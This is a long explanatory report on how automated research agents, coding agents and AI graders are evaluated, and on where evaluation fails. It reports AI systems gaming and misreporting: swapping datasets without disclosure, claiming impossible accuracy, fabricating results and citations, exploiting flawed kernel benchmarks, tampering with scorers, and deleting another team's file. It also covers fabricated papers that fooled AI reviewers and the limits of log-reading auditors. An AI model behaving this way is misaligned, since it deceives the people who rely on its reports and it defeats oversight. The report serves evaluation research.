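The first fault was choosing easy benchmarks (standard datasets on which researchers compare methods). Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, under meaningless names, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered, in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it chose any. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across the levels when it was given only the names, with 18.0% of its selections from the easiest level.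 That share rose to 47.1% when the researchers also gave it the best earlier score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

This looks like a search for flattering results, but there are other explanations. The system may have treated a high earlier score as a sign of an established benchmark. If it had been trying to beat the record, it would have had reason to avoid such datasets, because they leave little room for improvement. Only about a third of its research plans named any benchmark. Whatever the reason for the selection, a reader who sees four results cannot know about the other 16 datasets.

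Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to find out whether the systems peeked at the test answers. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a method that has learned the rule perfectly will score only 70%, so a score well above that ceiling is suspicious. They ran each system 20 times and found no peeking, but some runs changed the data. Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data in one run and made up its own dataset in another. The reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping, and the change was not disclosed in either paper. The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the data in five runs and sometimes left this out of its papers. It reported 100% accuracy in three of those runs and 97.5% in a fourth, although the ceiling was 70% or 80%. The systems had been told that the ceiling was the best earlier score, so these results would have looked like a breakthrough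 to a reader.

The third test offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. The researchers corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system that chose measures to make its results look better would report the higher one. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when it was the lower one. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used something else instead. Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence of deliberate misuse, and the choices look more arbitrary than dishonest.

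The last test produced the clearest result. For each of 20 projects, the researchers collected five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation had the worst test score, and had each system choose again which one to take forward. A system that chose properly, without using the test set, would have made the same choices.

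| System | Candidate chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems were designed to give the test scores, along with everything else, to the language model that picks the winner. The choice therefore depends partly on test results, which inflates the score each system reports. Developers could fix this simply by withholding the test scores. Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, both running on models that are now well out of date, but a stronger model in the same design would still receive the test scores.

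### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested how well an evaluator could detect these faults. Their auditor was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given written rules for spotting one fault at a time. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor reached 51% accuracy from the paper alone and 74% when it also had the trace logs and the code.

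| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

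The low score for papers alone is partly due to the experiment's design. Two of the faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To plant a data leak, for example, they describe changing the code, and the logs to match, but leaving the paper as it was, so an auditor who read only the paper had no evidence of the leak to find. However, the unsuitable benchmarks and the selection on test results occurred naturally, and the auditor did little better than chance on those too.

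The updated version, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), adds a fifth fault, the undisclosed replacement or alteration of datasets. Accuracy was 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the full record.

The remaining errors matter more in practice than in a balanced test. In the 2025 version, the auditor with full access missed 22% of the faults and raised false alarms on 30% of the clean projects. If one paper in ten has a given fault, the auditor would correctly flag 78 out of 1,000 papers and wrongly flag 270, so only 22% of its flags would be right. The overall scores in the 2026 version imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 16%, at which about a third of the flags would be right. An editor can use an auditor like this to choose which papers to check, but should not reject a paper because of a flag alone.

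Luo and colleagues also told the auditor which fault to look for, and they describe it as a set of rule-guided prompts that may not generalise to unfamiliar or deliberately concealed faults. A language model did the reading in both conditions, so the comparison shows what the records add for this auditor. A human specialist might learn more from the paper, or from the logs.

### 166 papers from one company

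Human reviewers have now examined a large set of such papers with access to the records. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a Fully Automated Research System built by their company, Analemma. The system started from nine topics in AI research and ran for 417 hours with access to a 160-GPU cluster. It produced 166 papers for about $186,000, or roughly $1,120 each.

Analemma published all of the papers, including weak ones and negative results, along with their proposals, code and logs. This guards well against selective reporting across projects, because anyone can count the failures. But Analemma later posted a small subset to a preprint server after people had checked those papers, so readers who found the work there would have seen a selected sample.

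Analemma also organised the reviews. It advertised for volunteers on social media, received 583 applications and chose 88 people, most of them doctoral students. Of the 88, 55 submitted reviews. Reviewers chose which papers to review. Two of the listed reviewers are Analemma researchers who co-wrote the paper about the system. The company's guidelines told reviewers not to mark papers down for being short and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this was not independent peer review. But most of these arrangements would tend to raise the scores, which makes the low ones more believable.

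The 282 reviews covered 140 papers. Reviewers used ICLR's scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average score was 3.17, and nobody gave more than a 6. Of the 45 papers with only one review, 14 (31%) reached the threshold, compared with 2 of the 95 papers (2%) that had two or three reviews. An evaluator who relied on single reviews would therefore have had a much better impression of the system.

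Analemma required reviewers to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output. They flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, or 27.9%. Twenty-one reviews described fabricated or unverifiable results, 22 described invented methods or comparisons, and 16 described invented citations. The system checked its numbers against the saved results and checked its references before finishing a paper, which was supposed to catch such problems.

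The flags were concentrated in papers that reviewers disliked. Reviewers reported integrity problems in 43.5% of reviews with a score of 0, but in only 2.0% of reviews with a score of 6. Filtering for quality would therefore remove many of the flagged papers, but not all. Of the three papers that Tang and colleagues present as representative of the reviewed work, one received scores of 6, 6 and 4, yet a reviewer raised integrity concerns about it.

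Tang and colleagues argue that text-only review would miss the most serious of these problems. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of reviewers who saw only the papers. The 27.9% figure also depends on how hard the reviewers looked. A third of the reviewed papers had only one reviewer, and a second might have found more problems.

### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

Volunteers took three weeks to review 140 of the FARS papers, and the other 26 got no review, so journals and conferences have a reason to use AI reviewers. An automated reviewer gave the papers an average score of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from the human reviewers.

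*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on papers with no research behind them. GPT-5 chose topics in AI, invented results, drew figures from them and wrote the papers. The researchers had it use five tactics, separately and together: claiming very large improvements, comparing its method only with weak rivals, adding precise error bars and links to "forthcoming" code, polishing the presentation, and hiding a gap in a mathematical proof.

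Three OpenAI models then scored the papers. To set realistic thresholds for acceptance, Jiang and colleagues had the same models score 200 real ICLR submissions from 2025, a year in which the conference accepted 32% of papers. The fabricated papers were accepted at rates of up to 82.0%. The reviewers often flagged problems in a paper and still gave it a passing score. When the researchers asked them to look for fabrication, the reviewers did barely better than chance.

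More reviewers would not have solved this. Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of a panel reaching the wrong verdict through random variation in its scores is at most

exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

where M is the number of reviewers, γ is the distance between the paper's expected score and the threshold, σ² is the variance of a single review, and the scale runs from a to b. The bound shrinks quickly as M grows. But "wrong" here means different from the verdict these reviewers would reach without random variation. If all of them tend to give a polished fabrication a 7, a bigger panel will settle on 7 with more confidence. The proof also assumes that the reviewers make their judgments independently, which is doubtful for three models from one company.

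Jiang and colleagues designed the fabrications to deceive, so the 82% figure does not estimate how often ordinary automated research gets past an AI reviewer. The reviewers saw only the papers and could not run anything. The experiment therefore does not show how they would have done with code and logs, which a fabricator would also have had to invent.

### Results without scientific reasoning

Researchers can also use trace logs to study how these systems reach their conclusions. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, such as simulating molecules, identifying the ions in a solution and working out the layout of a hidden circuit. They labelled the steps in the logs by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief. In 68% of the logs, the agent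 obtained a result and carried on without using it. It never revised a belief in 71%, and it used several independent tests to assess one hypothesis in only 7%.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that evaluation by outcomes cannot detect these failures, and that the way the agents work cannot justify the knowledge they produce. The evidence for this has weaknesses. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, none of which is near the current frontier, and Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the logs, including its own. More importantly, agents can apparently ignore evidence and still get the right answer. They ignored it most often, in 82% of logs, on routine tasks such as simulating molecules, where the best of them came close to full marks on the simpler versions. The figure was 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses, where they did worse.

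An evaluator can ignore the agent's reasoning when someone else can confirm the finding, because the reasoning is then only part of how the finding was produced. The reasoning becomes part of the evidence when the agent's judgment supports the claim, for example when the agent decides that an experiment has confirmed its hypothesis and nobody repeats the experiment.

Tests of outcomes can also reveal more than Ríos-García and colleagues allow. In their own study, repeated attempts showed that the agents were unreliable. On two of the hardest tasks, the chance that every attempt would succeed fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Another method is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes, much as Koyun hid the drug's identity from models that predict trial results. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data that supported the correct answers to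 a set of benchmark questions, and Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit. When the data were altered to support a different answer, the agents followed the new evidence in only 61% of runs. This method needs no access to the agents' reasoning, but the evaluator has to control the data and be able to run the agent again, and a journal that receives a finished paper usually can't do either.

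### Requiring the logs

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code with every paper from an automated research system. The main argument is that the system has already produced these records, so an honest author only needs to hand them over. The requirement would help reveal problems like the undisclosed datasets, which were clear in the code even when they couldn't be detected from the paper.

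Reading the records takes the most work. FARS used about 130 million tokens, or word fragments, for each paper. Much of that was probably the same text processed repeatedly, but even a small fraction would be more than a reviewer could read. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that stored reasoning, too, is usually too long for people to review. Luo and colleagues reply that AI auditors can read the records, but this brings back the false alarms. They also accept that journals will have to allow for storage costs and for proprietary systems whose owners may not want to disclose everything.

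The number of papers makes this harder. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, put the cost of the cheapest automated papers at about $15. In a model by Liu and colleagues, such papers increase reviewers' workload, and busy reviewers rely more on superficial signs of quality. This rewards papers that merely display those signs, which increases the workload further. In their illustrative example, writing for acceptance benefits researchers more than exploratory research does once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. To prevent this even if every ordinary review is superficial, a conference would have to guarantee careful audits for more than three-quarters of papers. For ICLR 2026, which had 19,525 valid submissions, that would mean over 14,600 audits.

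The example's parameters are invented, and the only consequence of an audit in the model is a careful review of the paper. If a conference also penalised authors for undisclosed data or hidden runs, it could probably deter them with far fewer audits, but it would need the records to prove a violation. This is a reason to collect logs from everyone even if reviewers open only a few. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, stored logs are not evidence of a sound process until someone checks them against definite criteria.

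Logs can also be incomplete. Language models do not always write down what influenced them, and some give no reasons for their conclusions. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that worked from a plan and spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs, so even a perfect log would not have shown which result led to which conclusion. The paper proposes a protocol that ties every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. However, an evaluator can catch selective reporting without the agent's reasons, using only the code, the data it used and the result of every run, which take up far less space than a full transcript.

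A dishonest author could edit the logs to remove faults, just as Luo and colleagues edited them to plant faults for their auditor to find. An agent that keeps its own records may also misreport what it did without anyone intending it to. FARS reduces this risk by having separate software assign tasks, check that outputs are complete and track progress. This would not stop a company from altering its own files, so having an outside party hold the records from the start would be a stronger safeguard.

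The hardest gap to close is that a complete and honest log of one project doesn't show whether the author ran and deleted nineteen others. Twenty attempts cost about $22,400 at $1,120 a paper, or $300 at $15 a paper. Authors would have to register each project before running it, as the researchers who used insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials did. Journals would still need a way to find unregistered projects.

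## Coding agents judged by automated tests

Software is easier to check than a research paper because an evaluator can run it. In a coding benchmark, an AI agent changes a project's code to complete a task, such as fixing a reported bug. The evaluator then runs a test suite, a set of short programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected answers. The agent gets the point only if every test passes. Nobody has to read the code or ask how the agent wrote it, which makes this a nearly pure form of outcome-only evaluation.

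SWE-bench Verified is the best-known example of a benchmark that judges coding agents by automated tests. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes it as 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue, a bug report or request filed on GitHub. A programmer later resolved the issue, and the benchmark reuses the tests that came with that solution. These tests stand in for the judgment of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

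### Three ways to pass

Suppose a calendar program gives February 28 days in every year, and an agent has to fix it. The test suite checks for 28 days in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 29 in 2028. Three quite different changes would pass:

- The agent gives February 29 days whenever the year is divisible by four. The program will be wrong in 2100, which is not a leap year.
- The agent makes exceptions for 2024 and 2028. The program will be wrong in 2032.
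- The agent pastes a second, complete calendar library into the project. Every date is right, but the maintainers now have two calendars to keep consistent and would probably refuse the change.

All three changes get the same score, but only the list of exceptions games the test. The divide-by-four rule is an honest mistake that whoever wrote the tests may also have made, and the second library is correct code that nobody wants.

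### Passing code that maintainers would refuse

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared automated scores with human review. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent could not see the human-written tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none could be merged into a project's main code without further work.

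That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing changes were ready to merge, there would be a one in 16 chance that none of the four were. The faults in those four are more informative. One lacked core functionality, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that repairs would take 26 minutes on average, a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole job, but called this estimate very rough.

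METR (2026) then ran a larger study with better judges. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers the source of each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although every one had passed the tests and a maintainer had once merged it. Human review is therefore a noisy reference measurement. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On average, the models' scores were 34.9 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests before this adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it. Those two gaps imply averages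 of roughly:

| Measure | Average over five models |
|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests | 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% |
| Accepted by maintainers, adjusted for the human baseline | 33% |

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes even after the adjustment. Its confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. At 55%, the adjusted average would rise to 41%, which still leaves a gap of about 16 points.

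Maintainers refused some of the changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but they refused others because the change broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. METR also calculated how long a task would take a person if Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at it half the time. The answer was about 50 minutes when tests judged success, but about 8 minutes when maintainers did.

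The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and it suspects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The most recent model in the study dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better. But the study's main finding is about how well passing the tests indicates that a change is acceptable, and the tests don't check any more when the agent is more capable.

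### A search for speed that found loopholes

The agents in METR's studies had little opportunity to exploit the tests, which they could not see. An agent that can try thousands of versions against a fixed test has more opportunity. In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels (small programs that run on the graphics chips used for AI) and then searched for faster versions. The evaluation code timed each kernel and checked its output against PyTorch's. Sakana AI reported that over 90% of translations succeeded and that about three-quarters of the operations ran faster than the originals. It advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

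The evaluation code for Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" had a flaw that let some kernels pass without a proper check of their answers. The company also found that the system could exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It tightened the evaluation, promised a revised paper and apologised to its readers. The news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* now includes that apology above the original claim.

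In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested their updated system on 200 tasks from the public benchmark KernelBench. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. In some tasks, the correct outputs were so small, or varied so little, that a kernel could skip work and still match them. KernelBench also tested each task with only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel could be tailored to that case.

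A few such kernels can distort an average. If the 3.13 figure is a simple mean, one false 100x speed-up among 200 tasks adds about 0.5 to it, and three or four would explain the whole difference.

The search made this outcome likely because it keeps the fastest kernel that passes, and a kernel that skips the work will be very fast. Reporting every attempt would correct for testing a worthless drug twenty times, but it would not have helped here, because the false results were repeatable and the timer was working. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls this a central failure of systems that repeatedly optimise code: an easily computed measure improves while the result the user cares about stays the same or gets worse.

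Sakana published its kernels, about 30,000 of them, so others could recheck them, which a list of speed-ups would not have allowed. To compare its own system with Sakana's on 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct for each problem, examined it for gaming, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed that check.

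### Cheating and quality in late 2026

Agents still cheat, some far more than others. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of the 20 models, and some of its figures come from press coverage by InternetUA (2026).

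| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than gaming a test suite. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and would have passed a test that measured only free space.

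The averages also don't show which scenarios the cheating occurs in. A rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in one of every five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24. The average would then understate the risk for a buyer whose work resembles that scenario. Because the scenarios test for cheating, the rates don't show how often the same agents cheat in everyday use.

An agent that doesn't cheat can still do mediocre work. Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 results, none of six models met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios, was among the six.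 *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in an earlier round in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

The October round had only 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so it provides little evidence about coding in particular. A single index score can also hide differences between kinds of work. Lee showed this for the two October leaders in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of the index, but scored 164 on software engineering, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1.

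Still, a buyer could not have learned from the index alone that the leading models fall short of Epoch's standard for employees. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores and real work diverge: benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

### Would better tests be enough?

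Many of these failures look like faults in particular tests, which someone could repair. The calendar example helps show how much those repairs would achieve. The table adds a fourth change, a correct fix that the agent copied from the project's later code on the web.

| Check | Divide-by-four rule | Exceptions for 2024 and 2028 | Second calendar library | Copied fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
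| Hidden test of February 2032 | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Added test of February 2100 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Review of the agent's steps for cheating | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Maintainer's review of the code | Probably caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |

Hidden tests can catch an agent that tailors its code to the tests it can see, but they may help less than hoped in practice. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) used hidden tests, AI graders and a check for edits to the test files to detect gaming by coding agents, and compared these methods with human review. Hidden tests improved detection only minimally. One likely difficulty is that code can also fail a hidden test because of an ordinary bug, so a failure doesn't identify a cheat. This matters to someone studying cheating, but someone who only wants working code can reject the code in either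 case.

A stronger suite covers more cases, but someone has to think of them. Random sampling is a weak substitute. The rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year fails in only three of the 400 years from 2000 to 2399: 2100, 2200 and 2300. A suite that tested 100 of those years at random would miss all three 42% of the time. Testing all 400 works here because the calendar then repeats, but most programs have far too many possible inputs for that. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for a claim that someone has stated precisely.

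Lange and colleagues strengthened their benchmark by testing each kernel with several kinds of input and starting conditions, which would expose kernels that worked in only one case. But adding tests can also make a suite reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that tests from past code changes can be too strict because the programmer wrote them to check one particular solution. This seems to have been a small problem in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed rejected changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue. However, those issues were not randomly selected, and the benchmark's creators had already tried to remove unfair tests.

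No test of behaviour can detect a copied fix, because the code is right. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human programmer's solution on GitHub in several runs, and METR had to exclude those runs. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this solution contamination and looks for it in agents' transcripts. Whether copying matters depends on what the evaluator is judging. If a company just wants its calendar program fixed, the program works equally well either way, though the copied code's licence may be a problem. But a benchmark uses the fix as evidence of the agent's ability, and copying spoils that evidence because the agent may be unable to fix a bug that nobody has solved.

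Cheating can inflate scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but trace logs showed that they had solved only 26.1% without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

Reviewing an agent's steps can also miss problems. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. The code can also be bad even when the log is complete and accurate. For example, an agent that openly pasted in a second calendar library would pass a review for cheating.

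Maintainers catch that sort of fault, and in METR's study they did so without seeing any logs. But reading code is slow, and the study's four maintainers covered only 95 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. They also rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted.

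## AI models graded by other AI models

A computer can test a program by running it, but a translation or an answer to a medical question has to be read and judged. An AI grader, a language model that scores another model's output, now often does this. Sometimes a model also writes the questions.

Suppose an evaluation uses three models. The first reads that a fire destroyed all of a museum's paintings except two landscapes, then writes the question "Did any landscapes survive?" and an answer key. The second model answers the question, and the third marks the answer against the key. After 10,000 questions, the evaluator has a precise score, but no person has read any of the material. If the first model overlooked the word "except", its key is wrong, and the second model is marked correct if it overlooks the same word.

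A person could provide a reference measurement by checking that the question makes sense, answering it independently to confirm the answer key, or re-marking some of the second model's answers. These checks catch different faults. For example, a person who re-marks answers using a wrong key will repeat the errors it caused.

Some published benchmarks include very little human rating. *SPM-Bench* (2026) generated doctoral-level questions about a kind of microscopy and had four AI models from different companies rate 200 of them. The paper calls the average rating of 4.08 out of 5 strong evidence of near-expert quality, but that audit included no human ratings. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), one person rated 50 generated tasks, and those ratings correlated with the ratings of three AI graders at 0.32 to 0.67. In *CHIMERA* (2026), AI graders from OpenAI and Google ranked mathematics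 and physics problems written by OpenAI and Google models above problems from a human-curated exam. The generated problems may have been better, or the graders may have favored writing by related models.

### Valid questions that were too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared machine-generated questions with human-written ones. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension benchmarks originally written by paid online workers, using Wikipedia passages from the originals. One, CondaQA, tests whether a model understands negation, as in the museum example. The other, DROP, tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting or subtracting figures in a passage.

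The model did badly with the instructions written for human workers. The researchers rewrote the prompts several times and had the model filter its own output. One researcher then checked samples of roughly 100 generated questions for each dataset and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid under the original guidelines.

Sixteen other language researchers and doctoral students compared generated and human-written items, and often preferred the generated ones because they followed the guidelines more closely. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. An evaluator who checked only validity would have had good reason to accept the generated benchmark.

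Gill and colleagues then tested how difficult the generated items were. They kept the items a researcher had found valid, paid people to answer them, and dropped any on which fewer than two of three people agreed. Five models took both versions. The CondaQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
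|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. Part of the DROP gap may exist because the original project required workers to write questions that an older model could not answer, while Gill's team did not require this of GPT-4-Turbo.

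The effect on rankings is less clear. The five models rank in the same order on both versions of DROP, but on CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last place to first. On a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires a model to answer the same question correctly for four versions of a passage, Llama drops from first to last, and the three OpenAI models take the top three places on questions that an OpenAI model wrote. Those questions may favour OpenAI models, but the percentages imply only about 44 sets of passages in each version of CondaQA, so chance could explain much of the change in rankings.

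*SHELF* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about rankings. It tests how well fairly small models sort and retrieve machine-written documents on assigned library subjects. Model rankings on these documents correlated with rankings on two natural collections at 0.870 and 0.765. However, 19.1% of the generated documents named their own subject class in their first 200 words, compared with 6.1% of documents from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books. Deleting such giveaway words lowered scores by about 3.4 points but barely changed the order of the models. A generated test can therefore rank models fairly well while exaggerating how good they are.

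### Graders that favour their own answers

A grader may give its own answers the highest marks because it is biased or, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, because it wrote the best answers. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing the marks that different graders give to the same answer.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by margins from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figures imply that it gave its own answers an average rank of about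 1.7, while the other models gave them about 4.7.

A bias of this size can change the result even with eight graders. In the combined ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol finished just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, with average ranks of 4.30 and 4.39. Leaving out each model's verdict on its own answers puts Sonnet ahead, at about 4.47 to Sol's 4.67.

Hiding the authors' names does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The graders are probably responding to a familiar style or kind of reasoning.

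Graders may favour related models for the same reason. Ansari and colleagues found an average preference of 1.27 places for answers from the grader's own family, but this includes the grader's own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) separates bias towards a grader's own answers from bias towards those of related models, using models that handle images as well as text. In nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the grader favoured the other model.

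Self-preference is not universal. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some graders underrate their own answers. *SHELF* found no consistent advantage for a grader's own family when models only had to assign each document to one of 21 subjects, a task that depends less on taste.

The bias grows when one model both writes the test and grades it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, then grade all three models' translations into English. Averaged over the four languages, each model came first in its own benchmark. Writing the test moved a model up by 0.09 to 0.24 places when independent software did the grading, and by 0.26 to 0.55 places when the model also did the grading.

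The bias arises partly because each model writes in its own habitual patterns, which it translates better than its rivals do. In an extreme case, 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara repeated the same phrases over and over. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which models have had little training because differences in quality are easier to see there. In widely used languages, all three models scored almost perfectly, which made any bias hard to measure.

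These comparisons use the other graders as the reference, so they can't detect a bias that all the graders share. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. Longer answers may be more complete, or all eight graders may overrate long answers. Doctors could settle which explanation is right, but the study's physician review was unfinished when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

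### Nine graders, about two votes

Evaluators often try to compensate for the faults of a single grader by using a panel of models from different companies. This helps more when the graders make different mistakes. Suppose each of two graders wrongly passes one bad answer in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will pass only one bad answer in a hundred, but if the second repeats 70% of the first one's mistakes, both will pass seven in a hundred. When both graders pass an answer, the evaluator can't tell from their agreement alone whether their mistakes are related.

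Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some of that difference is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain errors. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Replacing the graders on a panel with more accurate models may therefore make their errors more alike.

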